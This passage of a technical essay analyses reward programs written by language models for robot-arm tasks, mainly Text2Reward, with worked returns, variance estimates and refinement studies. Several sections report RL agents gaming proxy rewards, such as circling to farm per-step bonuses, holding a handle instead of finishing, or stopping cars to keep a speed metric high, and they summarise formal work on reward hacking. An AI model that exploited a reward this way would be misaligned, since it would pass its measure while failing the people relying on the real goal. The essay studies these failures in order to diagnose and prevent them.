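| Holds the handle just short of the target | 60 | 20 |
| Succeeds, and the episode continues | 100 | 33 |
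| Succeeds, and the episode ends | 5 | 5 |

If the episode continues after success, the robot gets a reward of 5 at every later step, so finishing the job is clearly best. If the episode ended at success, the single reward of 5 would be worth less than three more steps of holding (2 + 1.9 + 1.8 = 5.7), so the best policy would be to turn the handle almost to the target and wait there.

Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe two similar failures. In one, a designer wants an agent to ride a bicycle to a destination and adds a reward for keeping its balance. The rewards for balancing can add up to more than the reward for arriving, so the agent may learn to ride in circles if turning towards the destination risks a fall. In the other, a football robot gets a reward for reaching the ball and has too little incentive to shoot. According to the slides, weighting the rewards carefully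 might fix the bicycle problem but is tricky in practice.

The training episodes in Text2Reward probably did not end at success. Text2Reward lists a fixed number of steps per episode and reports using each environment's default settings. ManiSkill2's own published training runs also left resets on success switched off. The expert tap reward, too, makes sense only if the episode continues after success. It returns 10 on success, but a robot that stops just short of the target with a finger on the handle gets about 4 per step. If success ended the episode, three steps of waiting would earn more than succeeding.

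The language model's prompt doesn't appear to include this setting, so a reward program that works when episodes continue could fail after someone changes one line of the training script, even if the reward stays the same.

Rewriting every term in potential-based form would remove the danger of changing the goal, but it wouldn't necessarily speed up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that it sped up learning only marginally, but that its terms were much less sensitive to scale. That would be useful in programs written by a language model, which has to pick the weights without trying them out.

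### The door's movement as guidance

The few-shot door program lets us check whether removing the term for the door's position changes the goal or only slows learning. Suppose someone deletes that term and keeps the bonus for an open door.

The table shows how much more return the robot gets for the slightly sloppy 20-step pull described earlier than for leaving the door shut.

| Version of the few-shot door program | Discount factor 0.95 | Discount factor 0.85 |
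|---|---|---|
| As printed | +41 | −8 |
| Without the position term | +6 | −13 |
| As printed, with the closeness terms in potential-based form | +71 | +7 |

The position term is guidance in this program, because deleting it doesn't reverse the sign in either column. At 0.95, opening the door still gives the higher return, though the robot would have much more trouble discovering this. At 0.85, leaving the door shut was already better.

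The closeness terms do more damage because reward lost during a sloppy pull is never recovered. If these terms were potential-based, the gripper would recover that reward when it returned to the handle, and opening the door would earn the highest return at both discount factors.

The position of a door or lock can also be part of the goal. Leaving out the position term changes the goal if nothing left in the program rewards the finished task. If the few-shot door program had neither the position term nor the bonus, its reward would not depend on whether the door opened, and no amount of exploration would help. The Door Unlock program that Sun and colleagues printed, with its rotation reward fixed at zero, has this more serious fault.

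### A quick push with a hidden cost

If the user cares about damage, a damage term is part of the goal rather than just guidance for learning, because nothing else in the program measures damage. Omitting it matters more when the robot can gain more reward by being careless.

Suppose a push opens the tap in 10 steps and a grasp opens it in 20, and every later step pays 1. At a discount factor of 0.95, the returns are

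$$\frac{0.95^{10}}{1 - 0.95} = 11.97 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.95^{20}}{1 - 0.95} = 7.17$$

so the push is ahead by 4.80. If pushing also does damage that the reward doesn't measure, the omission changes which method is better only if the damage costs more than 4.80. Below that, the push is the right choice even with the damage included, and the missing term makes no difference to this decision.

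The 4.80 is a value discounted to the start of the attempt. If the scratch happens at step 10, as the tap opens, its penalty at that step has to exceed 8.03, the discounted value of the ten extra steps of running water. If only one push in ten leaves a scratch, the penalty for each scratch has to be ten times as large. At a discount factor of 0.85, the push is ahead by just 1.05, so a much smaller penalty would be enough to make it score worse. A user's opinion of scratches presumably doesn't depend on a setting of the learning algorithm, so the discount factor can itself put too much or too little weight on speed.

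The same timings show how the copied grasp bonus affects the goal. This table also includes the few-shot tap program. Its figures assume that the handle starts 1 radian short of its target and turns steadily, that the gripper is already at the handle, and that a pushing gripper gets the full reaching reward.

| Reward and discount factor | Push, 10 steps | Grasp, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per step once open, 0.95 | 11.97 | 7.17 |
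| 1 per step once open, 0.85 | 1.31 | 0.26 |
| Few-shot tap program, 0.95 | 67.9 | 62.5 |
| Few-shot tap program, 0.85 | 11.9 | 14.3 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, pushing is still the best method under the few-shot program. At 0.85, grasping becomes better because the bonus for holding the handle arrives early and the reward for an open tap arrives late. The bonus makes grasping the better method even though the task doesn't require it. A potential-based bonus could not have changed which method is best.

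*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives a general model of rewards that omit some of what a person values. A state has $L$ attributes, and the person values more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The robot's reward depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and increases with each of those. If the robot keeps improving this reward until the state settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. The paper also gives conditions under which the person's overall utility becomes arbitrarily low, however well the person chose the $J$ attributes.

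The tap doesn't quite fit these assumptions, because turning the handle past its target earns nothing more. Beyond that point, the robot has no reason to keep sacrificing the finish for a larger angle. But it can still gain by being faster. A harder push that opened the tap in 5 steps would earn 15.48, 3.50 more than the 10-step push, regardless of any damage to the tap. The result describes this pressure well, and the pressure continues until the arm can't move any faster. But the result concerns the end point of optimisation, and a policy that stops improving after a few hours of training may never get near that point.

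Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell discuss two remedies. The reward can refer to the whole state, for example by penalising changes to attributes the person didn't mention, or the person can revise the reward while the robot is acting. Text2Reward's rounds of human feedback are an example of revision, though they can't correct damage that the videos don't show.

### The door that doesn't have to stop

The few-shot door program has no term for bringing the door to rest, although the benchmark's success test requires it. Unlike the damage to the tap, this omission doesn't automatically make the reward conflict with the goal. The robot can pull the door past its target at any speed and slow it down afterwards without losing any of the bonus, so at least one of the best policies under the program also passes the test. Others may leave the door swinging, and the program rewards both kinds equally, apart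 from small effects such as the reward for keeping the gripper close.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues examined when this kind of indifference is safe, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the proxy, the reward used in training. The pair is hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

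$$J_2(\pi) < J_2(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ looks like an improvement under the proxy but is worse under the true reward. A proxy is a simplification of the true reward if it turns some preferences into ties but never reverses a preference or breaks a tie. Leaving out a minor condition would seem to produce a simplification.

Suppose the true value of an attempt to open the door is 0 if the door stays closed, 1 if it opens but keeps swinging, and 2 if it opens and comes to rest. A proxy that ignores stillness gives 0, 1 and 1. If the robot could only choose one of these three outcomes with certainty, the proxy would be a simplification of the true reward, and the pair of rewards wouldn't be hackable.

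But a robot in training succeeds only some of the time. Suppose one policy opens the door and brings it to rest in 80% of attempts, and fails to open it in the other 20%. Its true value is 1.6 and its proxy value is 0.8. A second policy always opens the door but leaves it swinging, so both values are 1. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy value by 0.2 and lowers the true value by 0.6.

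Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can choose among all policies, including those that act at random, a pair of rewards is safe from hacking only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. This is because an expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two rewards use different weights, some change in these frequencies will raise one sum and lower the other. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable pairs always exist, and they give a precise condition for when a simplification exists. The stricter result is the relevant one for training, which adjusts probabilities continuously.

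The result shows that a harmful change exists, but not how large the harm is or whether a learning algorithm would make that change. By this definition, almost every practical reward is hackable, including the expert rewards in ManiSkill2, so calling a reward hackable doesn't separate good reward programs from bad ones. The result does rule out the argument that leaving out a condition is safe because the proxy only misses a distinction and never reverses one.

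### Three ways to get a goal wrong

A proxy can differ from the goal in ways other than omission. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt sort the differences into three classes, and the robot rewards include examples of each.

| Class | Definition | Example from robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong importance | In the zero-shot door program, a static handle may be worth more than an open door |
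| Ontological | The proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same concept | Popov and colleagues used a brick's height to detect a grasp |
| Scope | The proxy measures the right thing over too little time or space | A test checks at one moment whether a door is at rest, when the user wants it to stay put |

Omitting a goal is the extreme case of misweighting, since it gives the goal a weight of zero. The classification is useful because the repairs differ. Changing the number fixes a wrong weight, but no weight will make the brick's height a reliable sign of a grasp.

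Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies of these kinds in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the network size or training time. More capable agents often got a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In one traffic task, the proxy was average speed, while the true reward was based on journey time. Small networks let cars merge onto a motorway. Networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic fast but left the cars behind them stuck.

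The sudden change matters for anyone who judges a reward program by the policies it has produced so far. A weak policy may behave well under a faulty reward only because it hasn't found the shortcut. But none of the four settings is a robot arm. Pan and colleagues also wrote both the proxies and the true rewards by hand, so their results don't show how often a language model's rewards have such faults.

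### When an error is harmless or even helpful

More recent theory looks at the learning process as well as its end point. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies errors in a proxy reward as harmful, benign or beneficial, according to how they affect the growth of the true reward during training. The analysis is meant for language models, where the policy picks a whole output, such as an answer to a question, and gets one reward for it. It covers a family of methods that includes PPO, one of the two algorithms in Text2Reward.

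In the simplest version of their model, learning about one output has no direct effect on the others. The policy gives each output a score and converts the scores to probabilities, and the score of an output $y$ grows at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the current average reward. An output with a middling reward can therefore grow faster than the best one if the policy already produces it more often.

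The tap can serve as an illustration, with each attempt counted as one output. Let success be worth 1 and holding the handle 0.4, the same ratio as 5 to 2 in the few-shot program, and assume some starting probabilities:

| Behaviour | Starting probability | Growth rate if holding is worth 0.4 | Growth rate if holding is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing useful | 0.89 | −0.045 | −0.009 |
| Holds the handle without turning it | 0.10 | +0.035 | −0.001 |
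| Turns the tap on | 0.01 | +0.0095 | +0.0099 |

With a reward for holding, the score for holding grows almost four times as fast as the score for turning the tap on. As holding becomes more common, the average reward rises towards 0.4 and turning the tap on loses much of its advantage. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near such a mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time. Giving that output a low reward can then speed up learning, even if the output is worth something and the low reward is therefore an error. They also show that rewarding partly correct answers can backfire if the model starts out noticeably more likely to produce those than fully correct ones.

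Two of the model's assumptions weaken this argument against shaping terms for robots, though it seems to apply to every kind of shaping term, since an untrained arm is surely more likely to grip a handle than to turn it all the way. The first assumption is that gradients are exact, so even an output with a probability of one in a million affects every update. A real algorithm learns only from the attempts it has made, and Popov and colleagues' arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack.

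The simpler version of the model also treats holding and turning as separate outputs. In the fuller version, raising the score of one output also raises the scores of similar ones. The few-shot program's grasp bonus therefore helps if a robot that grips well is more likely to turn the handle by its grip. It doesn't help a robot that could have opened the tap with a push, and in that case the bonus fits the description of a harmful error quite well.

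Some errors are benign because they affect outputs that the policy hardly ever produces. This suggests that the missing term for stillness does little harm early in training, when the robot can't open the door and so never earns the reward for a swinging door. Shang and colleagues show that training on the proxy and on the true reward leads to nearly the same policy up to a time $T$ (a continuous measure of training, not a number of steps) if the affected outputs start with a low enough probability. But the guarantee is short, because the required probability falls exponentially with $T$. If the outputs' feature vectors have length 1 and the reward error is at most 1, keeping the two policies within 1% of each other requires a starting probability below about one in a million for $T = 1$, and below one in 24 billion for $T = 2$. Once the robot opens the door in most attempts, the missing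 term affects most of what it learns from.

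## How much of the difference between prompts is chance?

The explanations for the door and the tap assume that the example program caused the difference in success, but GPT-4 can write different programs from the same prompt. Xie and colleagues sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7, at which it sometimes picks a less likely next word, so a second try could have produced a different weight, gate or bonus. If such differences affect success enough, one prompt can do better than another on a task even when the two are equally good on average.

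### How many programs are behind each curve?

Each ManiSkill2 learning curve in Text2Reward averages five training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix chance events such as the policy's first random movements. The paper doesn't report how many reward programs each curve covers, but it was probably one. In the README for their code, Xie and colleagues tell users who want to try their own reward to change only the path to the reward file. This isn't proof, because a script could still run through several files.

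If each curve comes from one program, the five runs measure how reliably a policy learns from that program. They contain no information about how good the next program from the same prompt would be. Suppose a researcher trains policies on $m$ programs from a prompt, with $s$ seeds for each program. The variance of the prompt's average success rate is then roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{m\,s}$$

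where $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation between programs and $\sigma_S$ the standard deviation between seeds. Five seeds for one program divide the second term by five and leave the first at full size. Five programs with one seed each would have taken the same number of runs and divided both terms by five.

Xie and colleagues had enough programs to do this. They generated ten for each task and prompt to count coding errors, but don't report training on them. The exception is a separate experiment on the Stack Cube task, where they sampled three programs from each prompt. Neither prompt solved that task reliably without human feedback.

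The zero-shot programs for the door and the drawer are nearly identical. Two separate answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 would rarely match so closely, so both programs may come from one answer. If so, both zero-shot results depend on one random sample.

Few-shot did better on four of the six plotted tasks (if the drawer is one of the four) and zero-shot on two. If a coin toss decided each task, a split at least this uneven would come up 69% of the time, so the count gives no reason to think that examples help on average. However, the count ignores the size of the differences, and the gap on Push Chair was large.

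The explanations are also weak because Xie and colleagues arrived at them "by checking the generated code" when they already knew which policies had done better. Two programs for the same task usually differ in several ways, and someone who knows the winner can nearly always find a difference that favours it. Xie and colleagues' explanation for the door task doesn't match the printed code.

The evidence that GPT-4 copied from its examples is much stronger, because it is unlikely to have reproduced twelve lines of the Pick Cube reward in order by chance. How much the copying changed the success rates is uncertain.

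### A study that varied both programs and seeds

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured how much results depend on the reward program and how much on the random seed. They used 13 simulated environments, nine of them small grid worlds from MiniGrid. In DoorKey, for example, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. In KeyCorridor, the key is in another room and the agent has to explore to find it. The other four environments involve continuous movement. In Reacher and FetchReach, an arm reaches for a target, and in HalfCheetah and Hopper, a simulated body learns to run.

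Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, wrote most of the rewards, and PPO trained the policies. In the main experiment, each of the ten seeds had its own generated reward program, so the spread of the results includes differences between programs. The table gives average success rates in six environments over the last 100 training episodes. "One attempt" means the model wrote the reward once, and "refined" means it revised the reward after short trial runs.

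| Environment | No added reward | One attempt | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Reacher | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |

The 58.3% average for DoorKey-8×8 has a standard deviation of 47.3 points, which is close to the largest possible for that average, so most of the programs must have worked either almost every time or almost never. On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did better without any generated reward.

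Wang and colleagues read the generated programs and sorted their faults into three types:

- **Reward flooding.** Small payments at every step add up until they swamp the reward for finishing.
- **Misread interfaces.** The program gets the meaning of an action number wrong, for instance, or reads a field that the documentation doesn't mention.
- **Weak shaping.** The bonuses are too small to guide learning. This type was rare and hard to tell apart from an ordinary failure of training.

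One DoorKey-8×8 program gave the agent a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal, so 50 steps forward were worth at least as much as success. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of attempts.

A milder case is the DoorKey program whose revisions Wang and colleagues follow. Its first version gave 0.25 once for opening the door and 0.01 at every step for holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps earned as much as using it. The grasp bonus in Text2Reward's few-shot tap program works the same way. In a short trial, agents trained on the first DoorKey version succeeded 29% of the time. Haiku then removed the holding bonus and added rewards for progress across the grid, and the trial success rate rose to 67%, then to 78% after another revision. The final version dropped the progress rewards and penalised the agent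 for standing still too long. Agents given full training on that version succeeded 99% of the time.

### Five programs by five seeds

Wang and colleagues separated the two sources of chance by holding one fixed at a time. On DoorKey-8×8, the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.3 points when they trained one program with ten seeds, and 47.5 points when they trained ten programs with the same seed.

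If those figures applied to Text2Reward, a prompt's average from one program and five seeds would have a standard error of about 47.5 points, and the difference between two prompts would have a standard error of about 67 points. The shaded bands around the curves would still look narrow, because they show only the variation between seeds.

A single fixed program or seed may be unusual, so Wang and colleagues also trained every combination of five programs and five seeds in four environments. The program's share of the variance is large if some programs do consistently better than others across seeds. The residual is the variance that neither the program nor the seed explains alone, including variance from programs that work only with certain seeds.

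| Environment | Program (95% interval) | Seed (95% interval) | Residual (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

Only the DoorKey-8×8 result is clear. The other intervals are so wide that the reward program could explain almost none of the variance or most of it. Each program was run only once with each seed, so the results also don't show whether the remaining variance comes from some programs working better with particular seeds or from other randomness in training.

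Two differences suggest that program effects will be smaller on ManiSkill2 than on DoorKey. ManiSkill2's robots move continuously, like those in Reacher and Hopper, where the estimated program share was lower. Chance can also affect a run in more ways in a physical simulation than on a grid.

Other features point the opposite way. Hopper already has a dense reward, so a generated program has less to add, while most ManiSkill2 tasks, like DoorKey, require several steps in the right order. The printed DoorKey program also adds its bonuses to the environment's reward for success, so even a poor program keeps that reward. Text2Reward's programs replace the whole reward, so a bad one can leave out the reward for success entirely. GPT-4's higher temperature (0.7, against 0.4 for Haiku) may also have made its programs more varied.

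Nobody has published the same measurement for ManiSkill2, but a spread between programs smaller than DoorKey's would still matter. If the standard deviation between programs were only 15 points, a comparison of one program per prompt would have a standard error of 21 points, however many seeds the researchers used.

### Does refinement work, or does the model just get more tries?

In Wang and colleagues' refinement system, a policy trains on the generated reward program for 500 episodes. The language model then receives its code again, along with the success rate, the average reward and any warnings. For example, a high average reward with a success rate under 20% triggers a warning about reward hacking. After at most three rounds, a new policy trains on the final reward program for 3,000 episodes.

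The refined programs did much better than single attempts, but the refinement prompt also added a fixed list of three common mistakes to avoid, which matched the three types of fault. Wang and colleagues therefore ran two controls, one with only the numbers from the trial run and one with both the numbers and the list.

| What the model received | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 58.3% | 31.2% |
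| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Numbers and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

On KeyCorridor, the list raised the average by 59 points (95% interval 32 to 84), which is hard to attribute to chance. The warnings raised it by a further 16 points, but the interval for that gain, −14 to 47, includes zero. On DoorKey-8×8, a single seed accounts for almost all of the apparent benefit of the warnings. With the list alone, that seed had a success rate of 1%, while the other nine averaged about 97%, the same as the full system.

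A few lines of written advice can change the results considerably. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether an example program would have had the same effect. The written advice in Text2Reward's prompt contained no warning about rewards that accumulate.

Extra training time explains little of the gain on DoorKey-8×8. Policies trained on single attempts reached 57.9% when given as many total episodes as the refined version, no better than before. On KeyCorridor, they improved from 31.2% to 54.8%.

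Extra tries explain more of the difference. In another control, Haiku wrote three independent programs, a policy trained briefly on each, and the best one went on to full training. The success rate was 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor, roughly what three independent tries should give. If 58.3% of programs for DoorKey-8×8 work perfectly and the rest fail completely, the chance that at least one of three works is 1 − 0.417³, or 93%. The same calculation gives 67% for KeyCorridor.

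The October 2026 revision of the study includes a stricter comparison using Haiku 4.5, the larger Claude Opus 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All the prompts had a full description of the interface and the same advice. Each refined program started from the program it was compared with, and the two used the same training seed.

| Model | Task | One attempt | Refined | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
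| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

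None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ten pairs can establish little, even in the clearest case, Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where refinement improved the result in four pairs and made no difference in six. If chance alone decided the direction of each change, all four would agree one time in eight. Multiplying that probability by six, to correct for the six comparisons, gives 0.75.

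The refinement system averaged 86.7% on KeyCorridor over ten seeds, but between 40% and 71% in the study's four smaller reruns, which used three to five seeds and newly written programs. A researcher who did fewer runs could easily have reported any of these figures as the system's performance.

The warnings can also do harm. The two runners have no yes-or-no test of success, so their success rate was always recorded as zero while their average reward was about 2,000. This triggered the reward-hacking warning in every round, and the model responded by removing useful terms. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning with one based on trends in the reward, which stopped the false alarms but didn't reliably improve the runners.

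### How many programs would a comparison need?

The usual formula for comparing two averages gives the number of independent programs needed for each prompt:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between programs and $\delta$ is the difference worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. For DoorKey-8×8, $\sigma$ is 47.5 points. If $\delta$ is 20 points, $n$ is about 88.4, so each prompt needs 89 programs.

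| Programs per prompt | Smallest difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 5 | 84 points |
| 10 | 59 points |
| 20 | 42 points |
| 50 | 27 points |
| 89 | 20 points |

The figures for small numbers of programs are slightly optimistic, because a researcher also has to estimate the standard deviation from those programs. With one program per prompt, the researcher cannot estimate it.

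The number of programs needed per prompt depends heavily on how much their results vary. For a standard deviation of 15 points, nine would be enough. Newer models' results may vary less. In the matched comparison, single attempts on DoorKey-8×8 had a standard deviation of 41.8 points for Haiku 4.5, 28.1 for Opus 5 and 1.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But DeepSeek's was 39.9 points on KeyCorridor, so a sensible first step is a small pilot to measure the variation on the task in question.

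Writing the programs costs very little. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 466 model calls logged for their matched comparison cost $9.49, or about two cents each. Training policies on the programs is the main expense. At Text2Reward's rate of half an hour to ten hours per policy, training on 89 programs for each of two prompts would take between 89 and 1,780 hours on one graphics card for a single task. Xie and colleagues ran the simulator without speed optimisation, so a current set-up could probably be much faster.

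### A fair test of examples

Several researchers have rerun Text2Reward, including Sun and colleagues with a later version of GPT-4. None appears to have repeated the comparison between zero-shot and few-shot prompts, so there is no published answer on whether an example still helps or hurts a current model.

To test the effects of an example's quality and relevance, researchers would have to vary them separately. For the cabinet door, the tap reward could be the more relevant example, since both tasks involve turning a part on a hinge, and the chair reward the less relevant one. Deleting the partial-progress term from each would give two flawed versions. With 45 new programs for each of the four prompts, researchers could compare 90 programs from good examples with 90 from flawed ones, then use the same 180 programs to compare relevant with less relevant examples. Adding a group with no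 example would test whether even the best example beats written advice.

The four examples are also a small sample. A result from one tap reward and one chair reward may depend on a quirk of either, so a general conclusion about relevance would require tests with other examples and tasks.

*Text2Touch* has 100 generated rewards for each combination of prompting strategy and language model, far more than most such studies. But they come from five searches of 20 programs each, and later programs in a search build on earlier ones, so for comparing prompts, the number of independent attempts is closer to five than to 100.

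Before training starts, someone who doesn't know which prompt produced each reward program could record the program's gates, units and missing terms and predict how well it will do. Correct predictions would be much better evidence for an explanation than reading the code after training. The records would also show, without any training, how often an example leads the model to add a grasp condition.

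Claims about a particular program take fewer runs to test than claims about a prompt. For the few-shot tap program, four versions would be enough: the original, one without the grasp gate, one with the constant 5 changed to the expert's 2, and one with both changes. The programs are fixed, so variation between programs doesn't matter, and five seeds for each, or 20 runs in total, would reveal a large effect. With only the gate removed, a push from 1 radian to 0.5 radians short of the target would still add just 0.013 to the reward, compared with 0.20 with both changes.

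## How can missing terms and shortcuts be found and repaired?

Xie and colleagues print a faulty reward program together with its repairs for only one robot-arm task, Stack Cube. The first program almost certainly came from a few-shot prompt. Nothing in it guides the robot towards letting go of the cube, and the trained robot kept holding the cube after stacking it.

To repair a program, Text2Reward gives the model the old code, along with a person's description of what the robot did and a suggestion for improvement. It also instructs the model to reconsider which steps are missing or wrong. The person sees a video of the robot and its learning curve, but not the code.

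### Two rounds of feedback on Stack Cube

In the first round, the person asked for the robot to release cube A after stacking it. GPT-4 loosened the program's success check, so that cube A only has to be motionless on top of cube B, even if the gripper still holds it, and added another 5 to the reward for letting go. It also wrote a new term, described in a comment as encouragement to release the cube, that adds 3 if the gripper is not holding the cube and subtracts 3 if it is.

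GPT-4 placed that new term inside the block that runs when the robot is holding the cube, so the condition for the +3 is never met. The −3 still takes effect and penalises the robot for bringing the cube to the right place.

After this round the robot sometimes completed the task and sometimes failed, so the person asked for a denser reward. GPT-4 limited the −3 to cases where the cube is motionless as well as in place. In all other cases, holding the cube now earns an extra 1. GPT-4 also added a reward for keeping an empty gripper near the top of cube B. The +3 for releasing now also requires the gripper to be more than half open, but it still can't run because it is inside the block that runs only when the robot is holding the cube.

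The table gives the total reward per step, assuming that the centres of the gripper and the cube coincide while the gripper holds the cube.

| Situation | First program | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube A held, 3 cm from its place | 2.85 | 2.85 | 3.85 |
| Held in place, still moving | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Held in place, motionless | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Released, in place and motionless | 5 | 10 | 10 |
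| Released, in place but wobbling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropped beside cube B, gripper still above B | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.72 |

The two rounds only slightly lowered the success rate needed to make releasing the cube worthwhile. Assuming a dropped cube stays on the table for the rest of the attempt, release has to work at least 53% of the time under the first program, 46% after the first round and 40% after the second.

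The bigger change is that the revised program rewards holding the cube still. The first program gives 3 for a cube held in place whether or not it is moving, so the robot has no reason to steady it before letting go. After the first round, steadying the cube raises the reward from 0 to 5. Once the robot has learned to do this, it only has to open its gripper, which is much easier to discover by chance than a clean release from a moving arm. If this is right, the robot learned to release the cube mainly because of the loosened success check, and the term labelled as encouragement to release had very little effect.

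The first repair also created a dip in the reward. A robot holding the cube 3 cm from its target gets 2.85 per step, but if it moves the cube into place, it gets about 0 until the cube stops moving. At a discount factor of 0.85, moving the cube into place and holding it there gives a higher return than staying 3 cm away only if the cube settles within three steps, or within ten at a discount factor of 0.95. This could explain why the robot succeeded only some of the time. The second repair removed the dip, so the reward rises at every stage, from 3.85 to 4, 5 and 10.

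The person who asked for a denser reward couldn't have known any of this without seeing the code. The request worked anyway, perhaps because it made GPT-4 rewrite the faulty part.

### How much did the feedback help?

Xie and colleagues gave two rounds of feedback on three few-shot and three zero-shot programs for Stack Cube. The success rate rose from zero to almost 100% with the few-shot programs but improved less with the zero-shot ones. They attribute the difference to the quality of the first program, and suggest that the model could write the rewards for whole stages first, then add the finer terms.

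An example program can therefore be useful even if the first policy fails. The Pick Cube reward gave GPT-4 everything except the last stage, and a person needed only one sentence to point out what was missing. A program with weak proportions throughout is harder to fix with such feedback, because the robot in the video does nothing useful and the viewer has little to comment on.

Three programs of each kind is a small sample, given how much individual programs can differ. Each round of feedback also gave GPT-4 another try, and the study had no control in which it rewrote the program without feedback. The researchers provided the feedback themselves. They limited it to what a general user would see, but used the specialist phrase "denser reward".

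In another experiment, user feedback revealed a missing term that the success rate didn't show. The instruction was to make the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, lie down. The printed zero-shot program rewards a low torso and penalises movement, but doesn't measure which way up the torso is. After seeing the result, the user could tell the model which side should face up, and the policy trained with the new reward made the Ant lie that way up. Without feedback, the researchers had judged 98 of 100 attempts at this task successful, which was fair because the instruction didn't mention orientation.

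Engineers who know a task well can write the missing stage from the start. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), a study of robots stacking irregular shapes, the hand-written reward for simulated training has five stages: grasp, lift, hover, stack and leave. Each has its own score from 0 to 1. The program finds the latest stage whose score is above 0.1 and returns

$$r = \frac{k + R_k}{5}$$

where $R_k$ is that stage's score and $k$ runs from 0 for grasping to 4 for leaving. (If no later stage qualifies, the grasp score counts even below 0.1.) A robot can earn at most 0.8 for a perfect stack, and gets more than 0.82 as soon as the leaving stage begins. No amount of holding earns as much. The later version of the benchmark's own task, in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, likewise includes letting go in its one-sentence description of the goal.

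### Eureka: many programs and a score

Human feedback takes a person's time in every round. Eureka, which appeared in the same year as Text2Reward, showed how to do without it. Its prompt gives the language model the environment's source code instead of example programs, and this code shows the name of every quantity the simulator tracks. The model writes a batch of reward programs, and the system trains a policy with each and selects the program with the best task score. The model then gets that program back, together with the values each reward term took during training, and writes the next batch.

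In the standard set-up, Eureka runs for five rounds of 16 programs, which makes 80 training runs for one task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used this set-up for their comparisons in *MLREF*.

Statistics for each term would have been informative for both of Text2Reward's disputed programs. With the few-shot tap program, a robot that has learned to grip the handle, but not to turn it the remaining 1 radian to its target, gets 1 for reaching, 1 for the grasp and 0.00009 for turning. A turning term that stays near zero throughout training suggests that its scale is wrong. With the few-shot door program, the closeness terms would rise while the position term stayed at about −2.8.

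However, the record has no statistics for a term that the program leaves out. If the reward program for a door task left out the door's position, the robot would do well on every recorded term but have a task score of zero. The model would have to use the source code and the task description to work out what was missing.

Eureka also tested starting the search from a human-written reward. This helped, and the search improved on the reward it was given even where that reward was poor. So a flawed program need not hold a language model back if the system can test many variations and has a reliable score for choosing among them.

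It is less clear that a poor example in Text2Reward's prompt could be overcome in the same way. The human-written rewards were for the task at hand, so they at least measured the right object in the right units. Text2Reward's examples come from other tasks, and the model gets only one attempt, without a score that could reveal that a copied constant doesn't fit.

### Checking a reward on recorded attempts

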